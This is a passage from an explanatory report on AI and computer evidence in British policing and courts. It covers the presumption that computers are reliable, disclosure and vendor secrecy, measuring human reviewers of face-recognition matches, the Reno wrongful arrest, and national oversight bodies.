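The government says the presumption was not the main cause of the injustice. The technology news site DIGIT reports that the government blamed deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, which a different presumption would not have prevented. An organisation that hides faults can indeed mislead a court under any rule, but the presumption made hiding them much more effective, because the subpostmasters had to produce evidence of a fault and the Post Office had the information they needed. In March 2026, Baroness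 Kidron asked ministers how people could contest a computer error without proper access to the system that made it, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

A police force needs to keep and disclose both the record of each search and what it knows about the tool's faults. British police chiefs knew about the bias in their face-search program for 15 months before the test report appeared. During that time, a defendant challenging a match would have lacked the best available evidence about false matches.

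The case against abolishing the presumption is that almost every prosecution now involves a computer, so the 1984 test, if it returned, could apply to every text message. The Ministry of Justice warned that making prosecutors prove that every device works could slow down trials. As a compromise, it suggested reforming the rules only for evidence that software generates, including AI output, and not for what a device merely records. The reform would exclude phone extraction reports, breathalyser readings and photographs. It would presumably cover a face-search result or an AI summary of a phone. This boundary is practical, but it means the reform would not address incomplete extractions.

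PROBabLE Futures (2025) proposes three levels of scrutiny, with the most for complex systems that produce probabilities, less for semi-automated tools and the least for regulated devices that follow fixed rules. This seems better than treating a breathalyser and a language model alike. The paper would also move the burden of proof to the prosecution, which has better access to the system. The proposal's weakness is that one commercial product may copy a phone, transcribe the calls and summarise the results, so courts would have to apply different levels to different parts of its output.

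Reform has been slow. The ministry's call for evidence closed in April 2025. Almost a year later, peers were still pressing for change, and one complained that the government's plan to use procedural rules would leave the "absurdity" of the presumption in place. According to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes*, the committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with those peers. The drafts were meant to promote compliance with existing conditions for admitting computer records. The committee also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. The drafts were for the part of the rules on hearsay, but the committee's *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made in June, did not change that part.

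The Post Office is opposing the first appeal over Capture, the software that some branches used before Horizon. Flinders (2026) reported in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that an influential group told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe.

### Telling the defence what the software set aside

Disclosure to the defence matters most when AI has selected what a person reads. The Home Office plans to legislate so that police can use AI to review and summarise material that officers currently describe file by file. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* argues that lawyers who used to ask what the prosecution missed will now have to ask why the system treated material as irrelevant.

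In its example, a fraud case with five million documents, a tool told to look for knowledge of the fraud may find "scheme" and "fake" but miss an innocuous email that helps the defendant. The article adds that some past disclosure failures happened because people didn't recognise the significance of material they had. Software won't necessarily repeat that mistake, and may spot connections that a tired officer would miss. But a person can explain in court why she thought an email was irrelevant, whereas a program's choice may depend partly on a prompt and partly on a model that the police didn't build.

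The defence therefore learns very little from a statement that "AI assisted with disclosure". It would be much more useful to provide the instructions given to the tool, its version, the number of documents that no person read, and the results of any random sample of those documents. Police could also let the defence suggest searches, since the defendant may know which innocuous-looking email matters. Some instructions could reveal an informant or a continuing inquiry, so a judge may need to decide what to withhold. In Solicitors Journal's *AI to transform police disclosure process*, the criminal lawyer Rebecca Smart warns about a "computer says no" culture, which is a realistic risk if the defence doesn't receive this kind of information.

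### The defence's right to inspect and the vendor's secrets

Vendors have a serious argument for secrecy. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) explains that they may have spent years and a lot of money on a method that a competitor could copy from court papers. Some companies might stop selling to police if they had to publish their methods. Secrecy can also protect investigations. *XAI-CF* points out that people accused of crimes could evade a forensic system if they knew how it worked.

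The defence's best argument is that a person may lose years of freedom because of the tool's output. A court would be unlikely to rely on a human expert's method if she refused to explain it, and a company that sells the equivalent of expert opinion should not get easier treatment. To challenge the output properly, the defence needs error rates, validation studies and some account of the training data. According to Mondaq, even the police who use a tool may be unable to get these details, in which case nobody in the courtroom can answer the defence's questions.

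The two sides' interests often conflict less than they claim. A judge can let a defence expert examine confidential material without making it public. The expert could also run the program on other frames from the till camera, which wouldn't require the vendor to reveal any code. If the defendant drops from third to fortieth in the program's ranking when the robber turns his head slightly, the jury should hear about it. Such a test won't expose every fault, so the defence should also get the vendor's list of known errors.

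If the vendor still refuses, the fairest solution is for the prosecution not to use the output as evidence. It may still have other evidence, such as the cash bag. Police can avoid much of this trouble by making access for courts and independent testers a condition of the purchase, because the vendor has the strongest reason to agree before the sale.

### What a jury can understand

Several specialists consulted by PROBabLE Futures thought that a tool's credibility in court would depend less on its sophistication than on whether lay people could understand what it did and how far to trust it. They seemed more comfortable with AI transcription, which anyone can check against the recording, than with a program that recognises an object from a witness's description, because any error in the description carries over into the result.

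They are probably right about what jurors will believe, but jurors could then accept a poor program because it is easy to describe and reject a better one because it isn't. However the program is explained, the jury also needs to know how it performed when tested on material similar to the evidence in the case. The American draft note suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

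The most common theme in the discussion was that the AI is rarely the real problem. A court may spend so long on the algorithm that nobody notices how weak the rest of the investigation was. In the robbery case, two experts could argue for a day about whether 0.71 is a high score, while the jury hears almost nothing about the car that no camera recorded. A defence lawyer may do better by focusing on the follow-up row of the one-page record than on the program's mathematics. Jurors may also invent their own explanations for gaps in the evidence, such as missing camera footage, so the prosecution should explain any obvious gaps.

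These are specialists' opinions, and the project published no figures with them. In the search-warrant experiment by Kennedy and colleagues, professionals treated a face recognition program much like an eyewitness, which gives some reason for concern. But the participants were not jurors, and nobody cross-examined the evidence in front of them. PROBabLE Futures plans two mock trials to test whether explanations that sound convincing in a laboratory remain convincing under cross-examination.

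## Training, supervising and testing the people who oversee

When a police force tells a court that a trained officer reviewed a match, the defence may ask how often that officer's reviews are right. The force can answer only if it has tested its reviewers on cases where it already knows the correct answer. Neither a training certificate nor a policy that calls for human review shows how accurate the reviewers are.

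### Four things to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught (the catch rate) | Wrong outputs that reviewers reject, divided by all wrong outputs | Easy test errors make it look high |
| Correct outputs wrongly overturned (the overturn rate) | Correct outputs that reviewers reject, divided by all correct outputs | A few dozen cases are too few to show a low rate |
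| Time per review | Time from opening an output to deciding on it | An open window doesn't prove that anyone is reading |
| Share accepted unchanged | Outputs accepted without any change, divided by all outputs | It looks the same whether reviewers are careful or careless |

The share of outputs that reviewers accept unchanged is the easiest measure to collect, because the software can count it without knowing which outputs were right, but it is also the hardest to interpret. If a tool produces 1,000 outputs and 20 are wrong, a team that studies them all and rejects exactly those 20 has accepted 98%. A team that rejects 20 at random has also accepted 98%, but on average it catches less than one error. A low share is also ambiguous, since the tool may be poor or the reviewers may be rejecting correct outputs.

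The time reviewers spend on each output is a limited sign of how carefully they check it. If they accept 98% of outputs after four seconds each, they can't have compared many faces properly. But slow reviewers may just be tired, so the force still needs to know how often reviewers catch the tool's errors and how often they overturn its outputs.

### How review can make a good tool worse

Take a tool that gives a yes-or-no answer, such as whether two photographs show the same person. It is wrong in 2% of cases. Reviewers catch 75% of its errors but also overturn 5% of its correct answers. Each correct answer they overturn becomes a new error, so the final error rate is:

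0.02 × 0.25 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.005 + 0.049 = 0.054, or 5.4%

In 10,000 cases, the tool alone would make 200 errors. After review there would be 540, because the reviewers would correct 150 of those errors but wrongly overturn 490 of the tool's 9,800 correct answers. The new errors outnumber the corrections because the tool is right far more often than it is wrong.

Review helps only when it removes more errors than it adds. If a tool is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers catch 75% of its errors, they break even when they overturn about 1.5% of its correct answers (0.02 × 0.75 ÷ 0.98). Even reviewers who caught every error would leave an error rate of 4.9% if they overturned 5% of correct answers.

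With a worse tool, one that was wrong in 20% of cases, the same reviewers would cut the error rate to 9%. At these catch and overturn rates, review reduces errors whenever the tool is wrong more than 6.25% of the time. In face-matching experiments by Carragher and colleagues, people using a 95%-accurate system similarly did worse than the system would have done alone.

A force can often improve the result by choosing which answers people review. Suppose that the tool answers "match" 1,000 times and "no match" 9,000 times, and that 100 of each are wrong. If the reviewers' two rates are the same for both answers, the results are:

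| What people review | False matches | Missed matches | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Every answer | 470 | 70 | 540 |
| Only the "match" answers | 25 | 145 | 170 |

Reviewing everything makes false matches nearly five times as common, because reviewers turn 445 correct "no match" answers into matches. Reviewing only the matches removes three-quarters of the false ones, but also 45 true ones. That is worthwhile if a false match could lead to an arrest and a missed one only means that the inquiry continues by other means, but it may not be if a missed match could leave a child in danger.

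The calculation is less simple for other kinds of output. An officer who wrongly rejects a lead loses it but doesn't necessarily accuse anyone else. A draft report or summary can contain several errors at once, so the tester should count individual statements instead of whole documents.

### Planting errors to find the catch rate

In live work, nobody knows which of the accepted outputs were wrong. A force can get around this by giving reviewers test cases that include errors it has planted. Carragher and colleagues did this in the laboratory, adding mistakes that the real algorithm had not made to see whether people would notice them. In a police unit, a test could run as follows:

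1. Someone outside the unit picks closed cases with well-established answers and removes anything that staff might remember.
2. That person replaces some correct outputs with plausible wrong ones, preferably mistakes that the tool has made before.
3. Reviewers work through the cases with their usual screen, time and staffing.
4. The tester calculates the catch rate from the planted errors and the overturn rate from the correct outputs.
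5. Reviewers see the answers and discuss what they missed.

If they catch 30 of 40 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 75%. Forty is a small number, so the true rate could be quite different. Wilson's formula, a standard method for percentages, gives a 95% interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.75, n is 40 and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 60% to 86%. With 160 planted errors and the same catch rate, it would narrow to between 68% and 81%.

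For a very accurate tool, measuring how often reviewers overturn correct answers matters more than measuring the catch rate precisely. If the tool is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers catch 60% of its errors, review helps only when they overturn fewer than 1.2% of correct answers. If they catch 86%, the limit is 1.8%. Either way, reviewers must accept nearly all correct answers. To show with 95% confidence that they overturn fewer than about 1.5%, they would need to review 200 correct outputs without rejecting any.

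A test with 40 errors among 240 outputs would also be unrealistic, because reviewers who meet an error every few minutes may stay more alert than those who meet one a day. To include 40 errors at the tool's real error rate, the tester would need 2,000 outputs. Reviewing them at a minute each would take 33 hours, or a little over three hours for each of ten reviewers. Each reviewer would see only about four errors, so the tester could judge how well the unit catches errors but would learn very little about any one person.

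Test errors should not be planted in live cases. A planted false match could send officers to an innocent person's home, and even if somebody withdrew it in time, the prosecution might have to explain to the defence why the file once contained false evidence. Adding known innocent people to a real candidate list is less dangerous, as long as the software always removes them.

Using closed cases avoids these dangers, but reviewers then know they are being tested, so they probably do better than in their ordinary work. Comparing review times gives some idea of how much better. If a reviewer catches 75% of errors in the test but spends 90 seconds on each test output and 15 on each live one, her score doesn't show that she catches 75% of errors in live cases.

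Tests also affect the people who appear in the test material. HMICFRS found that forces had kept some custody photographs that they should have deleted, and these should not be used in tests. Staff should not have to view abuse images just to have their accuracy measured. The unit should tell reviewers in advance that it runs tests and how it will use the results. If one poor score leads to discipline, reviewers will learn to reject anything doubtful, which raises their catch rate but worsens their overturn rate.

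### What training changes

Training is good at teaching facts and rules, and many British officers still need to learn some basic ones. The Home Office surveyed 779 users of the Police National Database in 2026. According to Biometric Update, about a third didn't know that a face match doesn't meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification. Nearly two-thirds couldn't recall any training on face recognition in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users answered, and the figures don't show whether those with recent training knew the rule better, but the rule is simple enough to teach easily.

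The national guidance and training are mostly for the operators who run searches, although investigators decide what to do with the results. Inspectors found that less experienced investigators understood the technology's limits less well and were more likely to ask for a search. LBC reported that in a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the technology and took inappropriate action.

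Training seems much less effective at improving the ability to compare unfamiliar faces. Carragher and colleagues describe this ability as rather resistant to training, though they cite one study that suggests otherwise. Experience doesn't reliably improve it either, as the Australian passport staff showed. Training for face reviewers should therefore focus on the procedure, and reviewers should be chosen based on their test results.

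A course that teaches only suspicion, such as one focused on wrongful arrests, may lead officers to reject good matches as well as bad ones. Carragher's participants gained more from the system's help if they trusted it more, which makes sense because it was right 95% of the time. They were members of the public, however, and the result could easily reverse with a poor tool. Running the planted-error test before and after the course would show whether officers had learned to tell good matches from bad ones.

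The College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* (2026) advises that officers who use AI should know their force's policy, understand the tool's limitations to avoid over-reliance, and remember that people make the decisions. This advice is sensible, but officers also need to practise on realistic examples and learn the answers afterwards, because remembering who makes the decisions does not help them catch a false match. For instance, a trainer could give them ten candidate lists, six of which do not include the person being sought.

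Forces also need to know who has had the training. The data protection regulator's audit of the Metropolitan Police found that the force did not refresh its training on live face recognition, which scans passers-by, or officially record completion rates, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. The regulator's earlier audits of five forces listed staff training and senior oversight among the areas needing urgent attention, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. In Scotland, a review recommended that police first work out what training their regular users need, Computer Weekly reported.

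### Reno: an untrained officer and a casino's match

In September 2023, the face recognition system at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, matched a visitor named Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on its property. Security staff stopped Killinger and called the police. He was carrying several identity documents with a different name from the banned man's, including a driving licence with his photograph. The officer who arrived, Richard Jager, was new to the job and phoned his sergeant. The sergeant told him to arrest Killinger so that police could check his fingerprints, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

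Jager doubted Killinger's licence because it gave a height a couple of inches different from Killinger's, and he suspected that Killinger had an accomplice at the state's licensing department, according to Biometric Update's *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*. Killinger spent several hours in handcuffs.

In January 2026, Jager testified that an arrest based on face recognition required corroboration and that there was none in Killinger's case, according to Killinger's complaint. Jager took full responsibility. He had received no training in face recognition before the arrest, This Is Reno reported. He said the department customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses as identification, and that he had made possibly hundreds of arrests on that basis. The department had no written policy on the technology. A former police chief said training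 officers on the software was not essential.

An officer shouldn't need training to take a photo licence seriously, so Jager's own judgment was part of the problem. But his department treated a casino's match as identification, and his supervisor confirmed that approach when Jager asked for help. Checking the fingerprints was a sound idea because they don't depend on appearance, but it was a mistake to make the arrest first.

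A city prosecutor who couldn't confirm that Killinger was the banned man eventually referred the case to a detective, Monique Sheahan. She watched body-camera footage of the banned man receiving his trespass notice and saw that he was not Killinger. She also found no evidence of a conspiracy at the licensing department. Court records show that she was under orders not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful, according to Biometric Update. Other officers therefore had no official report of the error to learn from.

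Nobody seems to know how often the system was wrong. The casino's security director testified that about 10% of alerts were false, while a former guard put the figure at nearly 50% and described false matches with similarity scores of 100%. The two may have been counting different things. If police routinely fingerprinted the people they arrested on a match, they could have found out, because each fingerprint result would show whether the match was right.

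In September 2025, two years after the arrest, Reno police held a training session which taught that a face match alone doesn't give probable cause. Jager has since attended training and says he wouldn't make the same decision again. That is encouraging, but he said it in the middle of a lawsuit, and it doesn't show what he would do at the end of a busy shift. In March 2026, a federal judge allowed Killinger to add the city to his lawsuit over its training. His lawyers have since asked the judge to find the city liable without a jury trial.

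### What supervisors should do

A sergeant who takes a call like Jager's should ask what would show that the match is wrong, and have the officer look for it before arresting anyone. The rest of a supervisor's work is less urgent but easier to neglect:

- Let people review outputs that could lead to an arrest only after they have passed a recent test.
- Read the source evidence behind a random sample of decisions, including outputs that reviewers accepted unchanged.
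- Look at the four measures every month, separately for each kind of output, and find out why they change.
- Give reviewers enough time, and let them stop before they get tired.
- Pause the tool if its errors increase, and tell everyone who relied on the affected outputs.

The last duty needs preparation, and the College advises forces to have contingency plans, work out how stopping one AI system would affect others, and have a process for complaints from inside and outside the force. Without a plan, a supervisor who finds a serious fault will be under pressure to leave the tool running.

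Gaps in police forces' audits of their face searches show how easily supervision can be required but not carried out. LBC reported that two of the 43 forces in England and Wales audited the required 1% of their records and ten audited more. In two others, the auditor couldn't access the database.

Even full compliance would reveal little in a small force. Some forces ran fewer than 1,000 searches in a year, so their auditors need to read at most ten records. If officers had failed to corroborate 5% of matches before acting on them, a random sample of ten records would miss every failure about 60% of the time. A better rule would require auditors to read at least 100 records, or all of them if there are fewer. This larger audit would still mainly test the paperwork, so it couldn't replace the planted-error test.

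### National bodies

In October 2026, the police watchdog, the IOPC, warned that officers risked committing "accidental" misconduct with AI. Its director general, Rachel Watson, said officers who thought they were doing the right thing could face investigation, and potentially dismissal, because they didn't know what their force allowed. She wrote to police chiefs asking them to review their policies, explain them regularly and train people to use AI in practice. The IOPC had two investigations under way, presumably including one into the Derbyshire detective, and knew of others that forces were handling themselves. Watson also told the Financial Times that misuse could cause trials to collapse (Luck, *Police officers at risk of accidentally committing misconduct by using AI inappropriately*).

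Four months earlier, Alex Murray, the interim director of PoliceAI, had been more confident. He said every force had a good policy on Microsoft's Copilot and would tell officers to "check everything that it produces", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*. He and Watson could both be right, because officers can break a good policy that nobody has explained to them. But an instruction to check everything is a weak policy unless it specifies what to check against and how long the checking should take.

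The government launched PoliceAI on 10 June 2026 with £75 million over three years. Its laboratory will test commercial and open-source models on British police tasks and let forces try them on data before putting them into use. PoliceAI will also publish guidance and help with training costs. The first version of its public register of police AI was due by the autumn, according to *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*. Each force's chief officer, rather than PoliceAI, will still decide whether using a tool is ethical and how officers should act on its output, according to the UK government.

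The published plans concentrate on the accuracy and bias of models, but reviewers' errors matter just as much to the final result. In the example above, the tool's 2% error rate would have looked excellent in a laboratory test, and nobody would have known that human review raised it to 5.4%. PoliceAI could build one set of planted-error tests and share it with every force.

Australia's federal police oversee their use of AI internally. They launched an AI strategy in September 2026, have a Responsible Technology Committee that oversees AI, and require a person to review outputs before anyone uses them, according to AI Tracker's *Australian Federal Police* (2026), which summarises the force's own statement. The force also does privacy assessments for AI projects and has promised to ensure its staff have the skills to use AI responsibly. To protect sensitive capabilities, it withholds details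 of how it uses AI, whereas the British register is meant to describe each tool's purpose, risks and safeguards. The British plan gives outsiders more to examine, although it too will probably have exemptions.

### Workload and loss of skill

A unit that receives 300 outputs a day and needs two minutes to review each one has ten hours of reviewing to do. If its only reviewer has six hours, she can spend 72 seconds on each output or leave some unchecked. Research cited by Carragher and colleagues shows that people compare faces less accurately under time pressure, and that their accuracy falls the longer they work, so longer shifts are a poor solution. It would be better to send her fewer outputs, giving priority to those that could lead to an arrest. Ministers say PoliceAI could free up the equivalent of 3,000 officers. Forces should subtract the time needed for proper review from that saving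 before they assign those officers to other work.

Over time, officers may lose the knowledge they need to notice a tool's mistakes, or never acquire it. London Assembly member Marina Ahmad argued in a November 2026 report that officers become experts partly by trawling through evidence and learning the language of drug dealing. If AI does that work, newer officers may be unable to question its answers. She recommends that these officers still do some of the work by hand, according to LBC's *Junior police officers told to 'do their own legwork'*.

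The argument is plausible, but nobody has yet measured the loss. Practice alone may not be enough, since the passport staff had plenty. A trainee could read every tenth phone extraction without the tool, then compare her findings with its results and those of an experienced colleague. She would get feedback, and the force would learn what the tool had missed. Some tasks aren't worth preserving this way, and few people would want trainees to grade abuse images by hand just to keep up the skill.

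Manual skill is also useful when a system fails. Ahmad wants every AI system the Metropolitan Police relies on to have a tested fallback, in case of a cyberattack or a vendor's collapse. If the fallback is to do the work by hand, the force needs enough people who still know how to do it.

### Who answers for a failed review

The officer whose name is on the record is the easiest person to blame, as Green warned in his criticism of human oversight rules. In Reno, Jager accepted full responsibility even though his sergeant had told him to make the arrest and his department had never trained him. These facts do not excuse him entirely. He had a photo licence in his hand, and if poor training were always a defence, officers would have less reason to look at the evidence in front of them.

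It is fairer to judge people by what they could have known and changed. An officer should answer for ignoring evidence that she had the time and ability to check. If nobody told her that a score of 100% doesn't mean certainty, whoever put her in that position is mainly at fault. Her supervisor is responsible for giving her 72 seconds for a job that takes two minutes, and the chief officer is responsible for adopting the tool without finding out whether review works.

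Senior people are sometimes held accountable for such failures. Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar* reports that, after the false Copilot material in the West Midlands case, the Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in the chief constable, and he announced his retirement two days later. But that case had many other faults, so it doesn't establish that a chief will be held accountable for an AI error alone.

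Blame also affects what a force learns. A reviewer who realises that she approved a false match last week can still prevent an arrest if she reports it today. She is much more likely to do so if the force treats a promptly admitted mistake more leniently than a concealed one.
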